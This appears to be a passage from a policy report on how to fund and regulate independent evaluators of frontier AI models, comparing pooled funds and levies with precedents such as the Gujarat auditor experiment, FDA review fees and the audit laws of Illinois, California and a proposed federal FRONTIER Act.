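AI developers can pay for evaluation without hiring the evaluators themselves, through either a voluntary pooled fund or a compulsory levy. Both could draw on developers' wealth with fewer conflicts of interest than direct fees create, provided the companies have little control over the money once they have paid it.

### How a pool separates payer from evaluator

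Evaluators can have a conflict of interest when they contract with the companies they assess, as Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind two new laws on AI auditors, pointed out in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). In the earlier model of repeat business, an unfavourable report is costly to the evaluator because it lowers the chance of renewal from r to s. If a fund hires the evaluator and ignores whether the developer liked the report, r equals s and the evaluator loses nothing.

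Pooling the money doesn't achieve this unless the fund also controls who gets the work. If each developer still chose its own evaluator and sent the bill to the fund, it could drop an evaluator it disliked, and r and s would not change.

Pooled funding would make evaluators independent of each company but not of the industry. An evaluator paid by all the developers together has little reason to favour one of them. But if it found that a whole class of models was too dangerous to sell, its report could reduce the revenue that pays for its work.

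Pooled funding also can't make a developer give evaluators access. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, can't stop a company from using the prospect of future access to influence current findings. A levy would have the same weakness unless the law also required access.

METR would have to decide whether its ban on taking money from AI companies also applies to pooled funds they pay into. It already takes small sums from governments, so it might accept money from a compulsory levy run by a public body more readily than from a voluntary fund run by the industry.

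### Five choices in designing a pool

The founders of a pooled fund have to decide who pays into it, what base and rate to use in calculating the payments, who allocates the money, and who assigns evaluators to companies. A mistake in any one of these decisions can undo the benefit of the others.

If only volunteers pay, a developer can save money by staying out and still benefit from greater public confidence in AI. A levy prevents this but needs a threshold so that it doesn't burden universities and small firms. The rules in Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a set of policy proposals from June, would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (calculations) and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A levy could use the same test, but it would miss a small company that found a cheap way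 to build a dangerous model.

Each possible basis for the payments also has a drawback. AI revenue is fairly easy to identify at OpenAI and Anthropic, but Google and Meta also use AI to sell advertising, and it is hard to say how much of that income is due to AI. A charge on capital spending would fall on whoever owns the data centres, so a developer that rents its computing would pay little. A fee for each new model would raise nothing for studying models that a company uses only internally, which may be its most capable.

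Legislators can fix a levy's rate and accept whatever it raises, or fix the fund's budget and divide the cost among the companies. With a fixed rate, the fund grows with the industry but shrinks when the companies' revenue falls. That could well happen after a serious AI accident, just when investigators have the most to do. With a fixed budget, the fund's income is steadier, but the companies pay for every increase and so have a reason to oppose it.

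Companies that pay into a fund can steer its grants if they sit on the body that allocates them. On a board of nine with four company seats, the companies need only one ally to win a vote. They could approve more research on attacks by outsiders and less on whether company managers keep their own safety promises. Each decision would look reasonable, and the companies wouldn't have to reject a critical evaluator openly.

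Even without company representatives, it would be hard to find board members who know the subject and have no stake in it. Evaluators know the work best, but they would be voting on their own income. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises the close ties among the 12 organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum, citing, for example, a METR board member who was previously a founding adviser at Transluce. On a board that allocates funds, that person would probably have to step aside whenever either organisation applied. Government appointees would have fewer such ties but could bring the political pressure that CAISI experienced in 2026.

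Whoever assigns evaluators needs enough of them to choose from. Only a few organisations may be qualified to test a model's knowledge of biological weapons, for example, and some of them may already work for the developer. A developer could also weaken the assignment by vetoing individual members of the evaluator's staff. The AI Evaluator Forum asks developers to embed several organisations with different expertise and let them report where they disagree. This would also help in a pooled system, because a lenient evaluator would risk having another contradict its report.

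### Proposals for a larger pool

The most specific proposal is *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025). Its model is TÜV, Germany's technical inspection system, which began after a brewery's steam boiler exploded in 1865 and more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. Koivula and Tlaie want frontier developers to create an AI Assessment Fund before a comparable AI disaster.

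The fund would choose and pay the assessors. Companies might contribute 0.05 per cent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI (models that can do many kinds of tasks). Koivula and Tlaie estimated this at $10 million to $50 million per company, close to what a large listed company pays for its financial audit. Philanthropists could also contribute. An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society, partly to avoid the legal problems that competitors can face when they pool resources.

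Koivula and Tlaie also want the fund to set entry requirements for assessors, approve evaluation methods and move assessors to a different company after a set period. Assessors would have a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions. A voluntary fund would have trouble imposing those sanctions, since a company could respond by leaving.

Capital spending is also a questionable base for a levy. Koivula and Tlaie chose it so that the fund would grow automatically with AI development, but the cost of testing a model doesn't rise in proportion to the cost of data centres. If all of the $725 billion that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to spend in 2026 counted, a rate of 0.05 per cent would raise about $363 million. OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent much of their computing, would contribute little relative to their importance in frontier AI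 development.

Anthropic has endorsed the general idea of pooled funding. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* links the company's September statement in favour of long-term pooled or government funding to its June framework. In that framework, Anthropic asked governments to fund evaluators or arrange pooled funding, and to support new organisations that want to become evaluators. It also listed a common industry fund as one possible way to protect evaluators' independence.

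The framework also addresses "evaluator shopping", in which a company looks for the least demanding evaluator. Government agencies could rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, and randomly assign highly rated ones to developers, particularly when the stakes are high. But Anthropic does not propose a levy rate, a base for the levy or rules for a board. A developer can support pooled funding in principle and still oppose any particular levy, so Anthropic's support will be easier to judge once there is a bill to support or oppose.

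### The AI Safety Fund

The industry already has a small voluntary pool, which the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page puts at more than $10 million. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which founded the Forum, contributed to the fund when it began in October 2023, as did the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn. Several of these philanthropic donors also give directly to METR or Epoch AI.

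The Frontier Model Forum's April 2024 announcement, *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, describes the Meridian Institute as the fund's independent administrator. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum has managed the fund directly since then. The developers that paid into the fund therefore belong to the organisation that now runs it. There is no public evidence that they have blocked a grant, but the fund lost its main structural protection because Meridian closed. A month after Meridian's announcement, Koivula and Tlaie cited its original role as a precedent for their own fund.

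The fund has made two rounds of grants. Its last open call closed in January 2025 and covered cybersecurity, biosecurity and AI agents. The Frontier Model Forum announced new recipients in December 2025 and plans to spend the remaining money on narrow research projects that address urgent bottlenecks. The fund therefore seems to be winding down rather than becoming permanent.

The fund's $10 million comes to about $3.3 million a year over its first three years, enough for five or six researchers at the $600,000 each assumed earlier. On that budget it can support useful research, but it doesn't assign evaluators to companies, and its contributors aren't required to contribute again. The table compares the fund with the two larger proposals.

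| Design choice | Koivula and Tlaie | Anthropic's framework | AI Safety Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Leading AI companies, perhaps with donors | Government or industry | Four developers and four donors |
| Base | Capital spending on general-purpose AI | Left open | None, since gifts are voluntary |
| Rate | 0.05% | Left open | None; over $10 million in total |
| Who allocates | Independent nonprofit with industry and civil society input | Left open | Meridian Institute, then the Forum |
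| Who assigns evaluators | The fund, with rotation | Possibly a government agency, at random | No one; the fund makes research grants |

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that auditors report differently when companies no longer choose and pay them comes from a two-year experiment with factories in Gujarat, India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and described it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996 the state had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor.

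Under the old system, auditors needed a new certificate every two years, each team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and no audit firm could work for the same plant for more than three years in a row. But auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300), less than it cost to take the measurements. Licensing and rotation, which also feature in proposals for AI, had evidently not been enough.

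The researchers studied all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. They randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system and left 240 in the old one. Under the new system, they assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor from a central pool. The flat fee of 45,000 rupees covered the average cost of an audit and left a small profit. Plants in the old system reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average.

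Staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually about ten days after the audit. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these checks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average fee stayed the same.

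Late in the second year, the researchers also checked plants in the old system. Across all pollutants, auditors there had falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the legal limit. The pattern was especially clear for particles in smoke, where suspiciously many reports fell between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit.

| Share of particle readings just below the limit | Old system | New system |
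|---|---|---|
| Auditors' reports | 73% | 39% |
| Independent checks | 19% | 14% |

Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent, or 23 percentage points. Some audit firms worked in both systems at once and reported more truthfully about plants in the new one, so the improvement can't have come only from better auditors joining it.

The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, and nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Better audits changed companies' behaviour only where the regulator was likely to act on them, and it reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for extreme violations. Plants slightly over the limit therefore had less reason to clean up.

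### Why the experiment does not isolate pooling

Every plant in the new system had a randomly assigned auditor who was paid a fixed fee from the pool and whose work might be rechecked. In the second year, all of these auditors became eligible for accuracy bonuses. The experiment shows that the package worked, but not how much the pool contributed. Duflo and colleagues judged their sample too small to test the four features separately. Testing every combination would have required 16 groups of only about 30 plants each.

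They also doubted that some of the features would work alone. If a pool paid the auditors but plants still chose them, auditors would want a reputation for leniency. Higher fees without repeat checks might make false reports more profitable. Random assignment might not help if the fee was too low to pay for real measurements.

The paper has weaker evidence about individual features. When accuracy bonuses began, reported pollution jumped in the treated plants but stayed flat in the others. Audit firms that had recently had a reading checked also reported more accurately about plants in the old system. Neither comparison was randomised, but both suggest that rewards and checks mattered in their own right. The paper has no similar evidence for the pool.

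The experiment can't show whether companies that pay a compulsory levy would gain influence over the fund, because the researchers had raised the money for the pool and the treated plants did not pay into it.

The results are hard to apply to AI. An evaluator can rerun a capability test, much as an engineer can return to a chimney and measure the same pollutant, but there is no simple check on a judgment that a developer could keep control of its model. Two honest evaluators could also disagree widely, as METR's three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon show, so a bonus for matching the second evaluator might reward conformity.

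Gujarat's regulator could also close a plant or cut off its water and electricity if it failed to submit an audit. Each year, about 30 per cent of plants in the treatment group still submitted none, often because they claimed to be exempt. A voluntary AI fund would have far less power over a developer that refused to cooperate.

Random assignment has another drawback in AI, because evaluators need time to learn how each company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where this initial learning takes a lot of work. A fund could assign an evaluator at random for two or three years and have another organisation repeat part of the evaluator's work. A 20 per cent chance of a repeat check might be enough to deter leniency. In the earlier example, leniency was profitable for an evaluator with five clients only if the chance of exposure was below about 7 per cent, although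 that assumed the evaluator would lose all its clients if exposed.

An AI fund could isolate the effect of assigning evaluators by paying for every assessment from the pool, letting developers choose the evaluator for half of them and assigning evaluators to the rest at random. If the true effect were as large as in Gujarat, where false assurances fell from 29 to 6 per cent, the fund would need about 39 assessments in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. At 20 assessments a year, the test would take nearly four years. It would probably take longer, because only a few developers would be involved and their assessments would resemble one another.

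### Drug-review fees

The US drug industry has long helped pay for its own oversight. In 1992 Congress allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to charge drug companies for reviewing their products, mainly because reviews were too slow. A company pays the same application fee whether or not the FDA approves its drug, and it can't take the application to a more lenient American regulator. Industry fees now pay for roughly two-thirds of the FDA's work on human drugs.

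The fees made the FDA faster. The General Accounting Office, an investigative arm of Congress, found in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. The share of drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons rose slightly, from 3.1 per cent of those approved in the eight years before the fees to 3.5 per cent in the eight years after. This is little evidence that the fees made the agency careless overall.

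The terms attached to the money may have done more harm than the money itself. Every five years, the FDA negotiates performance goals with the industry, including review deadlines. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with drugs approved at other times. The estimate is very uncertain because withdrawals are rare, and FDA staff disputed some of the data. AI developers would probably also ask for fast evaluations in return for paying a levy, and a tight deadline could help a dangerous model pass even if no company influenced the evaluator's opinion.

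Drug-review fees are large but not entirely secure. Congress has to renew them every five years, and in 2022 it did so on the day they were due to expire. The law also bars the FDA from collecting them unless Congress keeps its own funding for drug reviews above a minimum. A similar rule for AI would stop a government from using a levy as an excuse to cut the budget of its evaluation institute.

### The levy for the audit regulator

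After Enron's collapse, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. The listed companies provide most of the Board's money, each paying according to its market value. Brokers and dealers pay a smaller part, and the audit firms pay only minor charges. The Board draws up a budget, which was about $400 million in 2025, and the Securities and Exchange Commission has to approve it. Because the budget is set before the cost is divided, a fall in share prices doesn't reduce the Board's income. Congress doesn't vote on the money each year.

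Inspection seems to improve audits. Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign auditors of US-listed companies in countries that allowed the Board's inspections with those in countries that did not. Auditors who could be inspected were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. The study did not compare ways of paying for inspection, so it supports only inspection in general.

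Levy funding did not prevent KPMG, an audit firm the Board inspected, from hiring former Board staff and obtaining confidential information about which of its audits the Board planned to inspect. KPMG paid $50 million in 2019 to settle the SEC's case, which also covered cheating in internal training exams. An AI fund would need to keep its test questions and schedules confidential and limit staff moves between evaluators and developers.

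A levy can free an agency from the yearly budget process, but legislators can still abolish the agency. The Board's political position has been less stable than its funding. The SEC removed the Board's chairman in 2021, and in 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the Board and given its duties to the SEC, though that provision did not become law.

### Crash tests paid for by insurers

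Car insurers voluntarily pool money to fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US nonprofit that crash-tests vehicles and publishes the ratings. Insurers pay when drivers are hurt, so they gain from tough tests. Carmakers don't fund the Institute, so they can't punish it for a poor rating by withdrawing money.

The Institute's record suggests this gives it real freedom. In 2012 it introduced a test in which the front corner of a car hits a barrier. It first tested 11 luxury and near-luxury models and rated only 3 of them good or acceptable. Its own research found that drivers of vehicles rated good in an older frontal test were 46 per cent less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of vehicles rated poor.

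Carmakers still learned to do well on the test without protecting passengers as well as drivers. In 2016 the Institute repeated the corner test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had protected the driver well. Only one would have earned a good rating. Continuous funding from insurers allowed the Institute to then add a passenger-side rating. AI developers have the same incentive to improve only what evaluators measure.

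Insurers would find it harder to fund AI evaluation this way. An evaluator can't buy an unreleased model the way the Institute can buy a car from a dealer. Insurers also have little reason to pay for tests of risks they don't cover. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that insurers could offer lower premiums to developers that undergo credible assessments, but they recognise that AI risks may be global and affect many policyholders at once. They want laws that make developers liable for harm, which would give both developers and insurers a stronger financial reason to care about assessment results.

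### What a levy of 0.1 per cent would raise

Two press reports from 2026 allow a rough estimate of a levy's yield. Axios, in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, relied on unnamed sources. Reuters, in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, relied on one source. Neither figure is audited. Both are run rates, which project recent revenue over a full year, and the companies may not count sales in the same way. On these figures, a levy of 0.1 per cent would raise

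0.001 × ($70 billion + $65 billion) = $135 million a year

OpenAI would pay $70 million and Anthropic $65 million. If they passed on the whole cost, a customer with a $20 monthly subscription would pay two cents more a month. The levy would raise over 13 times CAISI's annual appropriation. Anthropic expects to invest an average of $200 million a year in its partnership with Accenture, about three times its share of the levy.

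A levy on actual revenue would bring in less while the companies were growing. If monthly revenue had doubled at a steady rate over the past year, the year's actual revenue would be about 72 per cent of the run rate. The table shows this case and several in which revenue falls.

| Scenario (illustrative) | Levy at 0.1% | Researchers at $600,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Reported run rates | $135 million | 225 |
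| Actual revenue, if monthly revenue doubled in a year | $97 million | 162 |
| Both companies' revenue falls by 20% | $108 million | 180 |
| Only OpenAI's revenue falls by 50% | $100 million | 167 |
| Both companies' revenue falls by 50% | $67.5 million | 112 |

Even the lowest figure would pay for the 77 researchers needed to answer four questions every quarter at five developers. Revenue would have to fall by about two-thirds before the levy could no longer pay for them. But a fund that had hired 225 people would have to dismiss half of them if revenue halved.

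A reserve would soften such a fall. If the fund spent $90 million a year, it would save $45 million a year at the reported run rates. If revenue then halved, the fund would be short by $22.5 million a year, and one year's savings would cover the shortfall for two years.

The legislature could instead set a minimum budget, as the audit regulator's system does in effect, and let the rate rise to meet it. With a minimum of $90 million and a maximum rate of 0.2 per cent, the fund could keep its full budget until the two companies' combined revenue fell below $45 billion, a third of the reported level. The companies would pay a higher rate when they could least afford it, but even 0.2 per cent would be a small cost for a business still able to train frontier models.

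## Laws that require companies to buy audits

From 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year, and a bill in Congress would require more of them. Such laws give evaluators a market that doesn't depend on donors, government budgets or developers' goodwill. But unlike a levy, they usually let the developer choose its evaluator, and a company that buys an audit only because it has to may prefer an undemanding one.

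### Steady demand and the lenient seller

A legal duty to buy an audit every year prevents a developer from skipping one because it is short of money or disliked its last evaluation. Auditors can then hire staff and develop methods before they have signed each contract. A member of the Carnegie Endowment's technology team, quoted in a statement on Capitol Releases, calls federal third-party evaluation "a very good way to build capacity".

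The law guarantees work for the profession but not for any one auditor. If every qualified auditor's report satisfies the law equally well, a developer can compare auditors by what each would cost it in total:

total cost = fee + p × L

where p is the chance that the auditor reports a serious failing, and L is what that finding would cost the developer in fines, repairs and lost sales. At the $600,000 per researcher assumed earlier, a team the size of Apollo Research's at OpenAI, six people for four months, would cost about $1.2 million. Suppose a strict auditor charges that much and has a 30 per cent chance of reporting a serious failing, while a lenient one charges $1 million and has a 5 per cent chance. If the finding would cost the developer $20 million, the strict auditor's total cost is $7.2 million and the lenient one's is $2 million. The strict auditor would lose the contract even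 if it worked for free.

A strict auditor could still win the contract if customers, insurers or officials trusted its reports more, and if that trust was worth over $5.2 million to the developer. That isn't much for a company with revenue in the tens of billions. But readers would have to know which auditors are strict, and investors who relied on credit ratings before 2008 often could not tell which rating agencies were.

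### One audit under the Illinois law

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois SB 315 on 6 July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), Illinois was the third state to impose safety and transparency rules on large AI developers, after California and New York, and the first to require yearly independent audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets out how an audit would proceed.

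The duty applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, each developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risks. These are risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It must also hire a third party every year to check that it complies. If time horizons keep doubling every four months, they will grow more than twentyfold between the signing of the law and the start of this duty.

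Because the developer writes the framework, the auditor mainly checks whether the developer keeps its own promises. The law could therefore encourage developers to make vaguer or less ambitious promises, so that they can pass the audit easily rather than risk a bad report.

The developer chooses its auditor, who needs no licence. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. It must also follow generally accepted auditing standards, though hardly any exist for frontier AI. A large accounting firm could probably qualify by hiring a few specialists.

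The developer may pay the auditor but can't make the payment depend on the result. Neither may have a "financial interest" in the other, but the Act does not define that term. It clearly covers shares, but it is less clear whether it would cover the money a firm like Accenture earns by helping businesses adopt Anthropic's models. The developer can also choose a different auditor the following year.

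The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises without taking notes or copies. The access clause does not mention interviews with staff or tests of models. The Act protects safety employees who report serious dangers to state or federal officials or to certain people within the company, but it does not list the auditor among those recipients. After the dismissals at OpenAI, employees may be reluctant to talk to an auditor without that protection.

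In the report, the auditor states whether the developer has "substantially complied", explains any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the state. The developer makes the redactions itself but must describe and justify them. State officials can request the report, but the Act gives them no clear right to an unredacted copy.

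Only the attorney general can sue over a violation. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. On the earlier estimate, a thorough audit would cost more than the maximum fine for skipping one for the first time. A well-known company would probably not skip its audit openly, because the embarrassment would hurt it more than the fine. But the fine gives it little reason to choose a thorough audit over a cheap one.

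The Illinois market will also be small. Five audits a year at $1.2 million each would bring in $6 million, less than a tenth of what METR raised in six months. Developers must share the state's cost of administering the law, which is in effect a small levy, but none of that money is for evaluators.

### California regulates the sellers

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that regulate AI auditors but do not require any developer to hire one.

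GovBuddy's text of *SB 813* (2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs). An IVO may accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the findings, and must report funding changes relevant to its independence. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the state's standards will count as relevant evidence but won't settle the case. A developer might hire an IVO to improve its position in court or to reassure customers.

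The other law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell the audits it covers without registering, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors may not seek or discuss a job with a company while auditing it. This rule would have applied to the METR evaluator who was in talks with Anthropic during an assessment of the company, if that assessment had counted as a covered audit. An earlier version also required a 12-month gap between auditing a company and working for it, in either order. Legislators gave up a useful protection when they dropped the gap, since credit analysts have inflated the ratings of their future employers. The law also exempts licensed accountants from some of its independence rules under certain conditions, presumably because they already have to follow their own profession's rules.

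The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports the agency's estimate that the 2025 version of the bill would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year. If registration fees had to cover $5 million and 50 auditors registered, each would pay $100,000 a year. Accenture could easily afford that, but for a small nonprofit it would equal a large part of a researcher's salary.

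### The federal bill

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill sponsored by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require companies to buy audits and auditors to hold a licence to sell them. It would set up two kinds of check for developers that have trained a model above the computing threshold used in Illinois.

"Large" developers would need a yearly compliance audit much like the Illinois one, except that auditors would also get access to personnel and systems. "Very large" developers would need this audit and continuing assessment by a licensed IVO. The IVO would judge whether the developer's precautions are adequate, so a company could not pass simply by keeping weak promises. At least every six months, the IVO would report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not edit the report first. An IVO that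 found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend use of the model.

| Law or bill | Who needs an assessment | Who pays | Who licenses assessors | Independence rules | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers with revenue over $500 million a year | The developer may | No one | No financial interest in each other; no pay tied to results | 1 January 2028 |
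| California SB 813 | No one | The assessed company may, at market rates | A state agency designates IVOs | No pay tied to results; no operational dependence | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | No one | Not stated in the digest | A state agency registers auditors | No job talks during an audit; no relationship likely to impair objectivity | 1 January 2029 |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | The developer may | No one | Same as Illinois | One year after enactment |
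| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Not stated, but the developer must "retain" the IVO | An under secretary of commerce | Independence from the AI industry, with details left to regulations | One year after the first IVO with spare capacity gets a licence |

The penalties are much heavier than in Illinois. A very large developer could owe up to $1 million for each day of a violation, or up to $365 million for a year without an IVO, so skipping the assessment would make no financial sense.

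The spending thresholds would spare small companies. In a statement, Rep. Jay Obernolte's office defends them as a way to keep smaller innovators out of "unnecessary federal red tape". But a dangerous model that was cheap to train could escape both kinds of check. The bill's revenue threshold for a compliance audit is $50 million over three years, much lower than Illinois's $500 million in one year. A developer that spends heavily before it earns much could therefore need an audit under the bill but not in Illinois.

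Cybersecurity Dive reported that under the June draft, CAISI, the government's own testing centre, would have certified the IVOs. The July bill gives this job to a new under secretary for AI security, appointed by the Commerce Secretary. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the bill the most promising proposal so far because it licenses assessors and does not fix technical standards in law. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes some in the industry complaining about the draft's "aggressive auditing regime".

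The bill is a long way from becoming law. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees the same day. By early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027.

### Europe's code and the White House Accord

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show they comply with the AI Act. Signatories promise to have qualified outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, with some exceptions. They must also give these evaluators adequate access, information and time, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*.

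The Code leaves open who pays the evaluators. Signatories promise some outsiders free access to models after release, which covers the price of tokens but not salaries. The Code also excuses companies from using an outside evaluator in some cases, including when they searched early and found no qualified one. Without a rule on payment, a company that offered too little might find no takers and then claim this exception.

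The White House Accord of September 2026 requires even less. It is a one-page voluntary agreement that President Trump called "morally binding", and it makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely. Trump encouraged companies to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, but CNBC notes that nobody has settled how to fund evaluators, how much access they should have or who they should report to. A developer could therefore claim to have honoured the Accord whether it hired a consultancy it does other business with or invited a nonprofit whose donors paid for the work.

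### Does a licence prevent rubber-stamping?

Fathom, the policy nonprofit that promotes IVOs, presented its model in June 2025. Under this model, the government sets a goal, such as adequate protection against catastrophic risk, and licenses private organisations that propose ways of checking it. These organisations compete for developers' business and can improve their methods without waiting for a new law. In its statement praising the FRONTIER Act, which it helped to draft, Fathom stresses that the government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work "does not hold up in the field".

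Its head, Andrew Freedman, argues that government oversight would keep evaluators from approving whatever their clients want. A licence does strengthen an evaluator's incentive to be honest, because developers that wanted a lenient report might stay with the evaluator after someone exposed its leniency, but they would have to leave if the government revoked its licence.

The government would first have to discover the leniency. The bill lets the under secretary order another assessment to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings. Suppose officials repeated one assessment in ten, every repeat exposed any leniency, and officials always revoked the licence when they found it. A lenient evaluator would face a 10 per cent risk of losing its licence, above the roughly 7 per cent that deterred leniency in the earlier five-client example. If officials revoked the licence in only half of these cases,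 the risk would fall to 5 per cent and leniency would no longer be deterred.

Licensing has worked poorly in other fields. Gujarat's certified auditors still filed many false reports when the plants they audited chose and paid them. The US government officially recognised Moody's and S&P in 1975, but they still overrated mortgage securities before the 2008 crisis. Licensing therefore seems to work only if officials also check the audits and act on what they find.

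Regulatory capture could weaken those checks, because developers have good reason to influence the licensing rules and far more staff to do it than any evaluator has. California's agency must include engineers from competing AI companies in the working groups that advise on its criteria. It needs their knowledge, but they will be helping to write standards for judging their own employers. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the two California laws, according to CNBC. A law that obliges nobody to hire an auditor is easy for developers to support, but their endorsement doesn't prove that the laws are weak. OpenAI also backs the IVO provision in the federal bill, which would cost it much more.

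Officials can also misuse their power over licences for political ends. After the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, an IVO might reasonably worry that an unwelcome finding could put its licence at risk.

Revoking licences would be harder if few organisations sold audits. Kevin Werbach, who leads an AI accountability centre at the Wharton School, told CNBC that the evaluation field is "not robust enough right now". Under the federal bill, developers must hire an IVO starting a year after the first one with spare capacity gets its licence. If only one or two had qualified by then, revoking a licence would leave developers unable to obey the law. Accounting had the same problem after Arthur Andersen collapsed and only four large audit firms remained. In 2005, prosecutors settled with KPMG over illegal tax shelters instead of charging the firm, which many observers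 attributed to fear of losing another.

The bill would ease the shortage by letting an IVO subcontract specialist work. For example, a consultancy could hold the licence and hire SecureBio for biological tests. The bill also requires a yearly government report on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are. The report would alert Congress to a shortage but would not increase the number of trained evaluators.

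The bill would protect licensed IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed. A victim could sue only for death or serious injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct, so an IVO that had carelessly approved a model would owe nothing, even if the model caused $1 billion in damage.

Some protection is necessary, and without it there might be no IVOs, because no evaluator with 30 staff could pay for a disaster on that scale and few insurers would cover it. But fear of lawsuits probably helps keep accountants honest, and the bill removes most of that fear for IVOs. Congress could instead cap damages for negligence at a multiple of the IVO's fee. If the cap were ten times the fee, an IVO paid $1.2 million would risk $12 million. It could probably insure against that loss but would still want to avoid it.

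The threat of losing its licence could also lead an IVO to report too many weaknesses. An IVO could lose its licence if a model it verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the weakness and recommended a sufficient remedy. Its safest course would be to list every weakness it could imagine. Developers and officials might then miss the serious ones among many minor warnings.

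Finally, officials can enforce a standard only if someone can measure compliance with it. The federal bill asks IVOs to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, and competent people could disagree enormously about both. Fathom itself recognises that the science is immature. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner article by one of its staff, warns that "we are flying blind". Until measurement improves, a lenient IVO could defend many of its conclusions as reasonable professional judgment.

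### How deep an audit has to go

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage founded in January 2026, has proposed four assurance levels for audits. The lowest resembles the outside tests that developers already arrange, with limited access and a fixed end date. At higher levels, auditors see more confidential information and rely less on what the company tells them. The highest is meant to be reliable enough for rival countries to base a treaty on, even if a company tries to deceive its auditors.

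Costs rise with each level because the audits need more people for longer. At $600,000 a year per researcher, two people for six weeks would cost about $140,000, six people for four months $1.2 million, and a permanent team of ten $6 million a year. The price of an audit could therefore vary widely, though these are not AVERI's figures. Illinois does not specify a level, so an auditor offering a deep inspection may have to compete with one charging far less for a shallow inspection. A law that set a minimum level would make bids easier to compare.

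Deep access also involves costs that have little to do with testing. In August 2026, AVERI ran safety prompts on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a secure enclave, a sealed computing environment that hid the prompts from Google and the model's internal workings from AVERI. According to MINT Research, the technical report found that the extra computing was under 5 per cent and that most of the expense came from legal agreements and code review. Regular audits could reduce this expense because the same contracts and software could be reused.

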